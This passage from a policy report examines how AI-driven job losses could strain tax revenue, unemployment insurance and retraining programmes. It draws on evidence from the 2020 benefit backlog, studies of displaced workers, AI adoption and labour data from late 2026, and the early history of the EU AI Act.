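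Britain has a value-added tax (VAT), which gives it some protection that the United States lacks, because people pay it on most goods and services whether the money came from wages or dividends. But Britain is more exposed in another way, because the largest AI companies are American and much of the profit could go abroad, as it does in Transformation Economy. When a British insurer replaces its claims handlers with an American AI system, the Treasury loses the tax on their wages, and the insurer can deduct the AI company's fee from its taxable profit. Dynan and colleagues don't study other countries or international flows of money, so their results would not easily carry over to Britain even if its tax rates were the same.

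### Taxing something other than wages

Price and Suresh recommend relying less on taxes on labour income and more on corporate and excise taxes, and stopping companies from avoiding tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. Raising existing rates would be the simplest change. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah says in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that this may be easier than creating an AI tax, if the aim is only to recover lost revenue. The usual objection is that higher taxes on capital discourage investment, and that investors can move their money abroad unless other countries raise their rates too.

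Raising the corporate tax rate would also fail if AI became very cheap. In the tax-return example, doubling the rate on profit to 30% would raise $144 from the monopolist, slightly more than the government used to collect, but nothing from a company selling AI at cost.

A token tax would raise some revenue in both cases. A token is a small piece of text, such as a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on each use of a model, collected by the seller. They argue that governments could enforce it with existing methods for monitoring computing power. But a 20% surcharge on $20 worth of AI raises only $4. To recover the original $135, the surcharge would have to be 675%, and many customers would then look for a seller abroad or run an open model themselves.

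Taxes on AI are also hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the US think tank American Action Forum, asks what would count as one robot or one token. Developers can change how their models divide up text, so a tax per token might encourage them to use longer tokens. A tax on the price would avoid this but bring in less as AI got cheaper.

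Others have proposed a compute tax, levied on the computing power that companies use to train models. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that the tax base would shrink as training became more efficient. It also says that the two aims of AI taxes, slowing AI down and raising revenue, conflict. A tax high enough to slow AI down will raise less money because people will use less AI, and one that raises a lot probably won't slow it much. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that a compute tax would also hold back productivity and push investment abroad.

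A more modest proposal is to end tax breaks for data centres. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, shared a draft plan in August 2026 to stop data-centre owners from deducting the full cost of equipment in the first year. Such deductions help explain why the effective tax rate on equipment is as low as 6%. Ending them would be much easier than creating a tax, and would raise money even if AI companies never made large profits. But it could slow the building of data centres, and in Korinek and colleagues' model, a shortage of that kind of capital pushes the average wage down.

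According to Brookings, Anton Korinek and Benjamin Lockwood would first move taxes from labour to consumption, and would tax AI systems themselves only once those systems were far more autonomous. A consumption tax works better than the alternatives when AI is cheap, because it also applies to whatever customers buy with the money they save. Poorer households spend more of their income, so the tax takes a larger share of it unless the government exempts basic purchases or compensates them. Receipts would also fall if millions of people lost their wages and cut their spending. The United States has no federal VAT and would probably need years to set one up, so it would have to start well before a jump in AI capabilities.

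Governments could also own shares in businesses, through a national investment fund or individual accounts. Dynan and colleagues see some advantages over a tax. As a shareholder, the government would benefit when companies reduced their taxes to pay shareholders more. A later Congress would also find it harder to give away a shareholding than to cut a tax rate. But a fund that borrowed to buy shares would bet public money on the stock market, possibly just before a crash in AI valuations. Shares in AI companies would also pay little if AI became so cheap that nobody made much profit from it.

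An interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog describes a token tax that would start very low and rise if AI caused significant job losses. The revenue would go to a new public agency that funds jobs. The tax would have an automatic trigger, a rule that changes a policy when an indicator crosses a set level, so Congress would not have to pass a new law during a crisis. It would cost little if the jump in AI capabilities never came. However, a tax tied to job losses would hardly rise if AI cut people's pay instead of their jobs, as it does in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

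## How welfare and retraining coped with earlier job shocks

The best evidence of how long people would wait for a first benefit payment comes from past job shocks, because economic models can estimate job losses but not these delays. In spring 2020, governments closed much of the economy within weeks, and benefits offices had to cope with their existing staff, computers and rules. The factory closures of the 1980s and the later surge of imports from China are better evidence of what happens to people whose jobs never come back.

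### American unemployment insurance in 2020

Employers in each US state pay a tax on wages into the state's unemployment insurance fund, which supports people who lose a job through no fault of their own. In mid-March 2020, Americans filed 282,000 new claims in a week, according to The Week's *Jobless claims double last week's record high with 6.6 million*. The weekly record at the time was 695,000, set in October 1982. Two weeks after the mid-March filings, Americans filed 6,867,000 new claims in a week, about 24 times as many, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020).

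The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* shows that the workload grew faster than the funding to handle it. Its annual figures are for fiscal years, which end in September.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving a first payment | 5.1 million | 29.7 million |
| Regular state benefits paid | $26.9 billion | $125.3 billion |
| State unemployment taxes collected | $34.6 billion | $36.9 billion |
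| Spending on administration | $4.0 billion | $5.9 billion |

The federal standard is for states to make 87% of first unemployment payments within two or three weeks. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit *COVID-19* (2022) found that states paid 67% on time between April and June 2020 and only 51% in the next three months. Over the year to March 2021, five of the 53 state and territorial agencies met the standard, and at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more.

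Payments got slower in the summer even though far fewer people were filing new claims. Offices were still working through the spring backlog, and the measure counts a payment only when it goes out, so it left out people still waiting in June. The backlog's effects lasted for years. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) reports that 61% of payments were on time in fiscal year 2022 and 69% in 2023, when unemployment was below 4%.

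Much of this capacity failure began before the pandemic. The federal government funds states' administration largely according to how many claims they handle, so funding shrinks during long periods of low unemployment and is lowest just before claims surge. *Unemployment Insurance*, a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, found that this funding fell by 21% between 2010 and 2019, or 32% after inflation. Florida nearly doubled its staff in 2020, but its claims that spring were 26 times the previous year's. New staff also needed training. Arizona normally took six to eight weeks to train people to decide claims, and could only cut this to five.

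Many states also relied on computer systems from the 1970s. States with newer systems started paying extra weeks of benefit 15 days sooner on average, but newer software did not guarantee prompt payment. Florida had modernised its system before the pandemic and still paid only 39% of regular claimants on time, while Louisiana paid 88%.

Old software even affected how much people received. Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit, partly because many states could not quickly program a supplement based on each person's wages. As a result, a Californian who had earned $600 a week received $900 a week in benefits, while one who had earned $4,000 received $1,050.

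### Who was covered, and who paid

Regular unemployment insurance generally excludes the self-employed, including most gig workers, so its definition of eligibility fails them if they lose their income in the same shock as everyone else. Congress created a temporary programme that covered them nationwide for the first time. An audit by the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that the first payments took an average of 38 days after the law passed, compared with 25 days for the $600 supplement. CBS News reported that the average wait was three days in New Hampshire and 60 in Nevada.

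This was fast by the usual standards of government. The Labor Department told auditors that a "swift rollout" of a new benefit would take at least 30 months. But states had no wage records for the self-employed, so at first applicants could certify their own eligibility. To process claims, 77% of the agencies that answered the inspector general's survey used staff who normally prevented and recovered improper payments.

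In the four states that the inspector general examined, 42% of the emergency benefits paid in the first six months were improper, and 14% went to likely fraudsters. Improper payments include those to people who may have been eligible but whose paperwork was missing. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (September 2023) estimated national losses to fraud at $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department thought this was probably too high, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), but did not dispute that fraud had been rampant early on. Because the existing rules left some workers uncovered, states had to build a new programme during a surge in claims, with few of the usual checks.

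The table above shows the funding failure most clearly, with regular benefits nearly quintupling while state tax receipts rose by only 6%. States borrowed from the federal government to keep paying benefits, and their debt peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026). California still owed $21.4 billion in January 2026. CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026) reports that the debt is growing and has cost the state's employers almost $6 billion in higher taxes. The Niskanen Center notes that California had finished paying off its debt from the previous recession only in 2018.

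Claimants barely noticed this failure, because the federal government lent freely to the states and paid for the emergency programmes itself. In fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the three largest programmes (the weekly supplement, the programme for the self-employed and the extra weeks of benefit) cost about $658 billion, three and a half times what states paid in regular benefits. Without that money, claimants would have faced poverty as well as delays in 2020. Eighteen states now have enough in reserve to pay a year of benefits in a typical recession, down from 31 at the start of 2020.

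### Germany and Britain in the same months

Germany relied on *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, in which employers cut workers' hours instead of laying them off and the government replaces part of the lost pay. In 2020 it replaced 60% of lost net pay at first (67% for parents), and more for people who stayed on the scheme longer. About six million people were on the scheme in April 2020, nearly a fifth of employees, and registered unemployment rose only from about 5% to 6.4%. Some US states have similar schemes, but The Century Foundation's *Weekly Statement On The Latest Unemployment Insurance Numbers* (2020) counted just 62,000 workers in them that month.

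*Kurzarbeit* was easier to expand quickly because employers applied on behalf of their workers, using payroll records they already had. One application could cover hundreds of people, none of whom had to prove their identity or phone an office. German employers and officials had also used the scheme on a large scale in 2009. The federal employment agency began 2020 with about €26 billion in reserve and spent about €22 billion on short-time work that year. But the scheme's definition of an eligible worker also excluded people in "mini-jobs", low-paid part-time work that is mostly exempt from social insurance contributions, and many of them lost their jobs.

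Britain's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, is closer to American unemployment insurance because people claim it individually. It received about 950,000 claims in the second half of March 2020, compared with around 100,000 in a normal fortnight. The Department for Work and Pensions moved about 10,000 staff to process claims and dropped face-to-face identity checks. By its own figures, it made more than 90% of the payments in full and on time.

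A single national online system helped Britain because officials could change a rule once rather than in 53 places. But Britain also had an easier task. Universal Credit normally makes its first payment five weeks after a claim, so a British office could pay on time and still be slower than an American one that had missed its deadline. Britain also had a furlough scheme, which paid employers 80% of absent workers' wages, up to £2,500 a month. It covered almost nine million jobs at its peak and kept most of those people from needing to claim.

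Britain's speed also increased overpayments through fraud or error, which rose from 9.4% of Universal Credit spending in 2019–20 to 14.5% the next year. The benefit is also means-tested, so a claimant with more than £16,000 in savings normally gets nothing, and a partner's wages reduce or eliminate the payment. Someone who lost a well-paid job could therefore apply easily online but not qualify.

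### When the job does not come back

Most layoffs in April 2020 were temporary, and research on permanent ones is much less encouraging. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow workers who lost their jobs in the 1980s after at least six years with the same employer. They compared these workers' pay with that of similar workers who kept their jobs. Six years after the job loss, those who had left struggling firms still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

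Layoffs reduce workers' later earnings much more when the economy is weak. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimated men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff. The average man lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his former earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Half a year of unemployment insurance covers only a small part of either loss.

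Competition from Chinese imports hit particular places as well as particular workers. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which made goods that China had begun to export. To separate China's effect from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment to import competition.

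Welfare spending rose only a little in the places hit by Chinese imports. For every extra $1,000 of these imports per worker, annual wage income fell by about $550 per adult and government payments rose by about $58 per person. Disability benefits accounted for about $8 of that rise, and Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme meant for workers who lost their jobs to imports, for 23 cents.

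*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that import growth had levelled off around 2010, but employment in the worst-hit areas was still depressed in 2019. Many workers did not move to places with more jobs. This is perhaps the strongest evidence against assuming that a labour market will recover before a benefit claim ends, although some of these areas were already in decline and unusually dependent on a few industries.

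### Retraining and wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining, and income support that lasted much longer than ordinary unemployment benefits. Two evaluations reached nearly opposite conclusions. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), for the Labor Department, matched participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance, and found that participants were earning about $3,300 a year less four years later. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others. Workers who happened to get a lenient investigator were more likely to receive help, but were otherwise much the same as other applicants. Those who received help because their investigator was lenient earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

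Hyman's design is more convincing, because people who choose two years of retraining may already have worse prospects than those who don't. The longer follow-up also gives trainees time to recover the wages they lost while studying. But even in Hyman's results, the annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year.

Other retraining programmes have had mixed results. A large randomised trial of federally funded training, reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017), found no gain in earnings within 30 months. In a 2005 study of displaced workers in Washington State, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that a year of community college raised long-run earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women, and that technical, science and mathematics courses produced the largest gains. For someone whose pay had fallen by 25%, increases of 9% to 13% would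 recover between a quarter and two-fifths of the loss.

The best results come from programmes that train people for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of 14–39% in the year after training. However, the programmes screened applicants carefully, and most participants had been earning very little. Percentage gains that large would be much harder to achieve for people who had been well paid, such as former lawyers.

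Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. The American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, was for workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000. It replaced half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers found work sooner and earned about $18,000, or 26%, more over four years. The extra tax they paid and the benefits they no longer claimed covered the program's cost.

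A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less successful. It offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly found a full-time job, but it raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points. Both schemes depended on other jobs being available.

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance's authority to enrol new workers lapse in July 2022. Federal payments to workers displaced by trade fell from $300 million in 2019 to about $10 million in 2025, so the United States would face an AI shock with less specialised help for displaced workers than it had before the pandemic.

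### What a software developer in San Jose would get

Software developers in San Jose, California, earn an average of $106.59 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A developer working 40 hours a week at that wage would earn about $4,264 a week, or about $221,700 a year.

California's formula would give her about half her wages, or $2,130 a week, but the state caps the benefit at $450. U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective July 2025* (2025) lists the cap and the maximum duration in each state. For a developer who earned the same wage elsewhere, the results would be:

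| State | Maximum weekly benefit | Share of former pay | Maximum weeks | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $450 | 11% | 26 | $11,700 |
| Florida | $275 | 6% | 12 | $3,300 |
| Washington | $1,152 | 27% | 26 | $29,952 |

California caps unemployment benefits at $450 a week, so anyone who earned more than about $46,800 a year would get the same amount. California EDD's *Quick Statistics* puts the average payment in September 2025 at $377, so the cap matters less to most current claimants. Some states have raised their caps. JD Supra's *New York State Drastically Increases the Maximum Weekly Unemployment Insurance Benefit* reports that New York's is now $869, after the state repaid about $7 billion of federal debt.

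If the developer's job search took 56 weeks, as it might in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, she would lose about $239,000 in pay. Her benefits would replace 5% of that, or more if high unemployment had triggered extra weeks of benefits. Suppose she then took a job at $45,000. If the old wage insurance scheme still existed and she was over 50, it would pay her $10,000 over two years, less than 3% of the gap between her old and new pay over that period.

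She might well have savings, severance pay or shares in her former employer, so this is not the same hardship as a waiter's in 2020. But people at her level of pay often have large mortgages. The cap also protects the state's fund from the full cost of layoffs like hers. California taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, so her employer pays at most $434 a year for her insurance. Raising the benefit to half of her pay would require a much larger tax base or another source of money.

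### How far the comparison with AI goes

The pandemic was probably a harsher test of benefits offices than an AI shock would be. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 13–14 million more people are unemployed. Even if all of them claimed benefits over two years, on top of the usual 5.5 million a year, states would make about 12 million first payments annually, well under half the number in 2020. Some of the rise in unemployment would also come from people staying unemployed longer, which adds no new claims. The exceptions would be states where layoffs came all at once or where criminals flooded the system with AI-written applications.

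The greater worry is that people may use up their benefits before finding work. In fiscal year 2025, with unemployment at 4.2%, 5.5 million people received a first payment and about 1.9 million ran out of benefits before they found a job. If job searches took four times as long, most claimants could run out.

The funding would be less certain too. In March 2020, Congress passed its main relief law within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency. The cause was obvious, few people blamed the unemployed, and most expected the emergency to end. Layoffs caused by AI would have no clear start date, and economists would probably disagree for the first year about whether AI was responsible. State unemployment funds held about $75 billion at the beginning of 2026, but they would need about $200 billion if a tenth of the labour force claimed benefits for six months.

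Short-time work would also be much less useful, because it suits jobs that will exist again in six months. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) studied Italy's scheme after the 2008 financial crisis and found that it saved jobs in the short run, but when a shock persisted, it kept workers in weak firms and made it harder for stronger ones to hire. A short-time work scheme for claims handlers might give them a year to look for other work, but a government that kept renewing it would be paying people to wait for jobs that AI had taken over.

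The effect of Chinese imports on manufacturing jobs is closer to what an AI shock might do, because the jobs did not return. In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed individual workers and found that high earners in exposed industries lost much less than low earners, largely because they could move to another employer with little loss of pay. A well-paid accountant at a furniture factory, for example, could take a similar job at a hospital. An AI shock could be worse for such workers, because if AI can do accounting, the hospital may not be hiring accountants either.

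Trade Adjustment Assistance also required investigators to establish that foreign trade had contributed to a layoff. Under an equivalent programme for AI, investigators would have to decide whether a firm cut 200 jobs because of a new model, a weak year or a manager's wish to impress investors. Insurance that covered any long-term displacement would avoid that question but cost more.

Finally, some of the people AI affects first may never appear in the unemployment insurance figures. The emergency programme for the self-employed ended in September 2021, so a freelance translator who loses her clients to AI is once again generally not covered. A graduate who cannot find a first job has no past wages to base a claim on. In California, for example, applicants must have earned at least $900 in a single quarter of the previous year or so.

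## What labour and adoption data show so far

By late 2026, AI could do far more paid work than a year earlier, but the main American economic statistics showed little effect. Unemployment was low, layoffs were rare and output was growing quickly. The clearest sign of trouble was that people in their early twenties were finding it harder to get jobs in occupations such as software development and customer service. Economists still disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

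### Paid projects that AI can complete

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much real freelance work AI agents can do on their own. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, any files the worker needs, and the finished work a professional produced. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

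An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

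This rise may matter more to employers than it first appears. Suppose checking the AI's work takes an hour, and redoing a failed project from scratch takes a person 11.5 hours. With a 2.5% success rate, trying AI first takes an average of 12.2 hours per project, which is slower than not using it. At 41.3%, it takes 7.8 hours, about a third less than without AI.

However, Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical work or contact with other people, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also made sure each brief contained all the necessary information. Office workers often have to find out what their manager wants before they can start, so an AI that completes 41% of these projects could probably do much less than 41% of an office job.

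### The American economy in late 2026

US unemployment was 4% in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of the workforce. New unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest in the series' history, according to Goldman Sachs. These figures rule out a wave of layoffs so far, but they are less reassuring about the future, because even Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has most of its job losses after 2027.

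Hiring was much weaker. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026 and cut 6,000 in November, when economists had expected growth. But some of this weakness has little to do with AI. Economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), partly because of investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody has become more productive by using it. Productivity is a better measure of AI's effect on work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and about the same as the average since the 1940s.

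Workers are also getting a smaller share of income. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the self-employed, which is partly why it is lower than the 60% labour share in Korinek and colleagues' model. Employees' share has been falling gradually since the 1970s, so AI can't explain most of the decline.

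Even so, the decline matters for public finances. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, a one-point fall moves about $320 billion a year from wages to other income. At the tax rates Dynan and colleagues use for labour and capital, the government would lose about $35 billion a year in tax revenue even if nobody lost their job.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could speed up many of its tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

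Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%.

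Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help them work. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

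Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation cuts the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI from 18% to 9%. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

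The other reason is that ADP's clients are larger than the average employer. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13% in the ADP records but only 2% in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in public data. In the government's monthly household survey, young people's employment in exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to other occupations and older workers. Young people's employment hardly changed in exposed occupations but grew by about 8% in others. Nearly all of the relative fall came after June 2025. When every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, the estimated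 fall shrinks to about 2%, which could easily be chance.

Meng and Chen found a relative fall of about 16% in administrative records, which sort workers by industry. Using the same method, they found falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession. Young people in these industries had similar relative losses long before generative AI existed. But there was no recession this time, and older workers in exposed industries have not lost jobs as they did in the earlier downturns.

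The main study that finds little effect, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. By December 2024, chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the study could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline.

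These studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The American studies compare occupations or industries, so anything else that hurt office work can look like an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard avoid this by comparing workplaces, but their method misses any effect that all workplaces share. For example, a firm that has no chatbots might still stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them next year.

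The Danish data also end before the gap appears in the American household survey, and before AI agents could do much freelance work. They provide good evidence that early chatbots did not reduce pay or hours, but little evidence about the effects of the agents of 2026. Firms have probably become less willing to hire beginners in exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible cause of some of the change, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

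### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 cuts between January and November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of them, a rise of 160%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site 中财网. In November, they blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October.

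In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, says the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. Challenger's figures rely on what employers say, and an executive who hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to blame AI because that sounds better to investors. In March 2025 New York State began asking employers to say on mass-layoff notices whether AI or automation was a cause, and at first almost none said it was.

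The number of layoffs blamed on AI is also small. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, so the 142,393 announced cuts blamed on AI over 11 months are less than 1% of the usual total for that period.

Figures on announced layoffs could also miss some of AI's effects, because a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this kind of hiring slowdown. The change in which industries blame AI may be more informative than the total. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger says insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, now cite AI in their long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

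### The argument that AI will spread slowly

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, uses legal research as an example. Creating a better language model is invention, building a research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool widely is diffusion. Most of AI's progress so far has been invention.

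A better model doesn't necessarily make a useful product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan warns that testing a model doesn't show whether products built with it are useful. A tool that is right 95% of the time may be worthless to a lawyer who must check every answer to find the wrong ones.

Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit much from a new technology. Factories gained little when they first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation slows adoption further.

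Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people can use AI without using it heavily. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In the Danish study, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, but only 7% used them every day. Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and offered training, 93% had used them and 28% used them daily.

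Most Danish users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks such as checking AI output. This fits Narayanan's prediction, which Lichtenberg describes, that people will do less of the core work themselves and supervise more.

Firms need little new equipment to adopt AI software, but they have to reorganise and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A firm only has to reorganise once, because after it has built its work around an AI system, it can switch to a better model almost immediately. A firm that set up a system when agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects could use the same system with an agent that completes 41%.

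The Remote Labor Index also weakens the argument that tests are a poor measure of usefulness, because it is based on finished work that clients would pay for. But as long as AI fails most of the time, someone still has to check all of its work.

National averages can hide losses among small groups. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an 11% fall in employment for some of them hardly changes the total. The Danish average could also combine gains for some chatbot users with losses for others.

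Even if AI spreads slowly, layoffs could come suddenly. Goldman Sachs expects AI to eventually displace up to 9% of American workers, about 15 million people, mainly during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Goldman expects low hiring and low layoffs to continue for another year before AI has a larger effect. If Goldman is right, a government could see several calm years and then face the accumulated job losses all at once, when its tax revenue is already falling.

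### Why governments may find out too late

None of the main American sources of labour statistics is quick, detailed and precise enough to show which workers AI is affecting.

| Source | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly unemployment claims | Less than a week | Graduates who never find a first job |
| Monthly household survey | About three weeks | Changes in small groups, such as young programmers |
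| Monthly payroll survey | About three weeks, then revisions | Workers' ages and occupations |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Most of a year | Workers' occupations |
| American Community Survey | About nine months after the year ends | Changes from month to month |
| ADP payroll records (private) | About six weeks | Many small firms |

The figures published soonest can mislead. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that in December the government cut its estimate of September job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. In November employers cut jobs, but the unemployment rate fell because 178,000 people left the labour force and the rate counts only people looking for work as unemployed. Economists found the November report hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

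The household survey records age and occupation, but it includes too few people in each group to detect small gaps reliably. Meng and Chen calculate that for the period up to June 2025, the gap for young workers had to reach about 11% before the survey had an 80% chance of detecting it. The survey also has no results for October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped officials from collecting data. Britain's Labour Force Survey has had worse problems. Fewer than a fifth of the people approached in 2023 responded, and statisticians suspended the usual unemployment estimates for several months.

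Administrative records are more precise but slow to appear. In November 2026, Meng and Chen had data from the Quarterly Workforce Indicators only up to the last quarter of 2025.

Some governments have started collecting better data. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) told statistical agencies to study AI's effect on jobs using data they already collect. Statistics Denmark helped Humlum and Vestergaard link their survey to pay records, which let them compare workplaces that promoted AI with those that didn't. In California, researchers have used unemployment insurance claims to look for AI-related job losses, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

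Recording people's occupations would be an inexpensive way to improve the data. American employers already report each worker's wages to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask what job the person does. Adding this would show much sooner which occupations had stopped hiring, though not whether AI was responsible.

Policy has already been too slow for some young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their findings in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. The gap was about 15% then and 19% a year later, when economists were still debating the cause. If Congress created a new benefit for these workers in January 2027 and it took the 30 months that the Labor Department considers normal, payments would begin in July 2029, when someone who was 22 at ChatGPT's release would be 28 or 29.

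## How AI regulation has coped with real jumps, 2022 to 2026

Capability jumps have already tested laws about AI itself. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. In 2026, models with exceptional hacking skills appeared in the United States, which had no federal law about releasing them.

### The EU's AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission published a draft AI Act in April 2021 that classified AI by what people used it for. It would have banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. Most other uses would have faced few or no rules. The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, which a developer trains once and other people then use for many purposes.

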